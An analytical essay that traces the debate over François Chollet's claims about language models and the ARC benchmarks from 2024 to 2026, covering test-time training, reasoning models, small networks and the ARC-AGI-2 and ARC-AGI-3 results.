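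Franzen and colleagues interpret their own gains differently. They think language models often already have the abilities ARC requires, and the difficulty is getting the models to use them reliably. The scores alone don't show which view is right, because 64 training steps might teach a model a new rule or only make one it already had easier to apply.

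## Refutation or confirmation: the dispute from December 2024 to 2026

Chollet took the 2024 contest as confirmation of what he had told Patel. In the contest report, Chollet and colleagues point out that among language models that predicted grids directly, all the top ones used test-time training and no frozen one scored above 11%. To them, this gap shows "the inability of the classical deep learning paradigm to generalize to novel tasks".

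### Is 11% the limit for frozen models?

The MIT group's model scored 18.3% without test-time training, which is above the 11% limit, but this doesn't refute the claim by itself because the score comes from the public tasks, where systems often do better. Chollet and colleagues list four commercial models that ARC Prize prompted directly on both public and semi-private tasks. The models' semi-private scores were between 56% and 86% of their public ones. At those rates, the MIT model would score between 10% and 16% on the semi-private set, a range that includes 11%.

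A better counterexample in the same table is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on the semi-private set when prompted directly and allowed one attempt. The frozen models from BARC and from Cole and Osman had reached 18% on the private set, so the limit for frozen models on hidden tasks was at least 18%.

Retraining still made a large difference, since the best retrained models scored about three times as high on the private set. But a frozen model that solves 18 of 100 hidden puzzles is generalising to new tasks, though badly. Chollet could reply that BARC had trained on 400,000 generated puzzles and may have recognised some of the rules. The same objection would apply equally to the retrained models, most of which had been prepared in a similar way.

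### Shallow and deep recombination

Chollet and colleagues also think that retraining works for the same reason as program search, which is that both solve a new task by recombining pieces the system already has. Program search starts with a few general operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and chains many of them together. A language model's weights contain a vast number of specialised functions, and a short round of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors, blends some of them into a version of the model that suits the task. Chollet and colleagues call program search deep recombination and test-time training shallow recombination.

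This theory explains why retraining helps while preserving Chollet's picture of a language model as a store of patterns. It also fits BARC's results, in which the program writer was better at puzzles that combine several steps. But Chollet and colleagues reported no measurements of what changes inside a model when it retrains, so the theory was only a plausible guess in 2024. It can be tested, because it implies that retraining should achieve little in a network with nothing stored to recombine.

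### The case against Chollet

Critics can object that the ARChitects won by adjusting an ordinary language model with gradient descent, the same procedure that had trained it. Chollet had said that strong generalisation would need "a different type of model", so his broad claim looks wrong, at least for ARC. His best reply is that a network that keeps learning is a different system from the same network frozen, as his 2019 definitions imply. This reply works for what he said about frozen models, but not for his complaint about the "parametric curve", because a retrained network is still a parametric curve.

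Another objection is that Chollet seems to count both failure and success as support for his view. When language models failed on ARC, he said they could not adapt, and when they succeeded after retraining, he said this proved that they could not adapt without it. His narrow claim can still be tested, because a frozen model that answered directly and did well on new puzzles would refute it. No such model appeared in 2024. GPT-4.5, though much larger than its predecessors, later scored only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

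The broad claim is harder to test because Chollet's 80% condition, set in June 2024, excluded models trained to anticipate the test. Nearly every team trained its model on ARC-like puzzles, so he could invoke that exclusion against almost any result.

A third objection is that models with frozen weights can adapt through what they read, and Ryan Greenblatt's system is the best early example. GPT-4o read each task's demonstration pairs and wrote thousands of Python programs. Software ran the programs on the pairs, and the model tried to repair the most promising failures. The system scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard. Both scores are below the 51% Greenblatt had cited in June but far above what GPT-4o scored alone.

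Chollet can answer that this is program synthesis guided by a neural network, which he had recommended for years, and that most of the performance comes from the search. He and his colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. But a generator that ignored the demonstrations would almost never find a correct program in a few thousand attempts. GPT-4o must have learned something about each rule from its prompt, even though it needed software to check its guesses.

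### OpenAI's o3 and the wider term

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's new model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training tasks, but its weights did not change during the test.

In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet conceded that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He could have dismissed the score because o3 was trained on ARC tasks, but he didn't, which counts against the suspicion that no result could change his mind.

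Still, o3 did not fit his account of the contest, in which frozen models failed and retrained ones succeeded. Chollet classed both o3 and the retrained models under a wider term, test-time adaptation. The Decoder describes this as any method by which a model changes its own state to handle an unfamiliar situation. Examples include program synthesis and "chain-of-thought synthesis". ARC Prize (2025) explains that one can regard a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language. A model might propose a rule, notice that it fails on the second demonstration pair, and write a better one. On this view, the model is searching for a program, much as Greenblatt's software did.

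This is broader than what Chollet told Patel in June 2024, since o3 was also frozen by that standard. It is closer to his 2019 paper, where the state that changes doesn't have to be the weights.

If any change of state counts as adaptation, GPT-4o adapts whenever someone gives it three demonstration pairs. One could exclude GPT-4o by requiring a system to construct a solution for the task and revise it before answering. This distinction is useful and fits the large gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, but it is a matter of degree, since an ordinary chat model can also write a few lines of reasoning and correct itself.

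o3's own results suggest that adaptation comes in degrees. ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original puzzles, keeps the grids but asks solvers to combine ideas in new ways. Early in its life, The Decoder reports, GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it and o3 only 1% to 2%. A system that matched people on the first set of puzzles could barely begin the second.

### Networks without large puzzle collections

Many critics suspected that the 2024 systems succeeded because they had trained on huge collections of generated puzzles. By contrast, Isaac Liao's CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters, starts with random weights and trains only on the task it has to solve. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on a consumer graphics card.

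CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a task. Its training penalises errors in reproducing the known grids and complexity in the description used to produce them. Listing every cell would take a long description, so the network does better by finding the regularity behind the grids, which it can then use to fill in the missing output.

This result is hard to reconcile with the recombination theory. Random weights contain no library of learned functions, so gradient descent must have built at least some of what the network needed. Chollet could correctly answer that a designer can build knowledge about grids into a network's structure, but that knowledge falls far short of the vast store of patterns his theory assumes.

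Somewhat larger networks have done better. VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats the puzzles as images, scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (Hu and colleagues, *ARC-AGI Is a Vision Problem!*). The 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, from scratch in an hour and a half. He used the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden.

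A fairly good score on the original ARC therefore doesn't require large collections of generated puzzles. These systems are evidence against Chollet's claim that fitting a parametric curve yields only local generalisation, since a small parametric model fitted largely to the puzzles themselves solved about half of them. They don't show that language models can adapt, because none of them is a language model. The systems did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where CompressARC scored about 4%, Vakde's model 7% and the Tiny Recursive Model 8%.

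### Test-time training in the 2025 contest

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, and test-time training again produced the winning score. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, reached 24.03% on the private set. NVIDIA describes their main model as a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. They retrained it on each task in the style of the ARChitects, combined it with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, and used large amounts of synthetic data.

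The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their 2024 model with one that revises its whole answer several times. MindsAI came third. ARC Prize credits test-time adaptation and augmentation for the top scores in both years.

Outside the contest, commercial models had already scored higher without being retrained on each task. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by making the model check and refine its answers. NVARC cost about $0.20 per task, Opus 4.5 $2.20 and Poetiq's system about $31. Test-time training was therefore the best method for small models on limited hardware.

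ARC Prize suspected that these large models also had help from their training data. In its tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the digits in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had clearly trained on ARC material. ARC Prize calls this "overfitting on knowledge", meaning that even if the hidden puzzles never leak, they may resemble the public ones closely enough for a reasoning model to benefit. ARC Prize could not say how many points this added.

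### The 85% target falls in 2026

Commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after that. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which its publisher updated in September 2026, reports scores of about 54% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. By April the best score was 98%.

Contest entrants, who still had to work offline, caught up by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. A different 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", a phrase that does not show how much came from changing weights.

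In another 2026 entry, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03%. This supports Chollet's long-standing preference for hybrids, but the far higher scores of that year show that the combination was not the only way to improve scores.

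### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid and the permitted actions but gets no rules or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as they do.

The Decoder reports that Chollet saw only two possible positions at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Either AGI is possible, and a true AGI will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. The first results fit the second position. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

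Within nine months the situation had changed. The standard test software keeps only the notes a model writes from one move to the next. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date of report, 2026 | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | not reported |
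| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

The first two rows come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal.

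The adapter helps a model remember its own work but gives it no knowledge of the games. Its effect suggests that forgetting caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. A low score under the standard software was therefore weak evidence that a model could not adapt.

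With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Chollet defines intelligence by this kind of efficiency, and measured by experience alone, Astra was more efficient than the people ARC Prize had tested. However, the comparison does not control for prior knowledge, and Astra had far more of it. ARC Prize says Astra's success is not proof of AGI.

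None of this required retraining a model on each game, a point Zeng and colleagues make explicitly. Their software has a frozen model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games using two Claude models, with the second replaying any game on which the first scored below 80%. Tufa Labs, the company that MindsAI had joined, won an interim contest prize with a similar idea. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entry as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%.

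### Who gets the credit?

These systems write programs, so Chollet can again say that they succeeded by the method he recommended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another critic of pure deep learning, responded similarly to Astra after ARC Prize found that it recorded each game's state and rules in a compact notation it had invented. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world.

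Both men had good reason to think that symbols would help. But Chollet's broad claim was that language models were an off-ramp, and in these cases a language model wrote the symbols. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which gave it no code interpreter to check its work. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so it may contain more than a conventional language model. Without evidence that it does, the results count against Chollet's broad claim.

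Chollet has partly changed his position. In September 2026, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. He has kept the test he stated in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Chollet announced his test before the scores rose, which weakens any charge that he is moving the goalposts.

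### The forecast about test-time training

One of the two predictions Chollet and colleagues made in the 2024 report was that every frontier system would adopt program synthesis or related search methods within one to two years. This was largely right if reasoning models count as searching for programs, as Chollet thinks they do.

They also predicted that test-time training "or a derivative" would become popular from 2026 and be the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike their training data. Test-time training remained central to the ARC contest in 2025. But the frontier models that went from under 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 did so with longer reasoning, better memory and code, and nobody has credited their scores to retraining on each game. Unless "a derivative" covers those methods, the second prediction has so far failed for the leading models.
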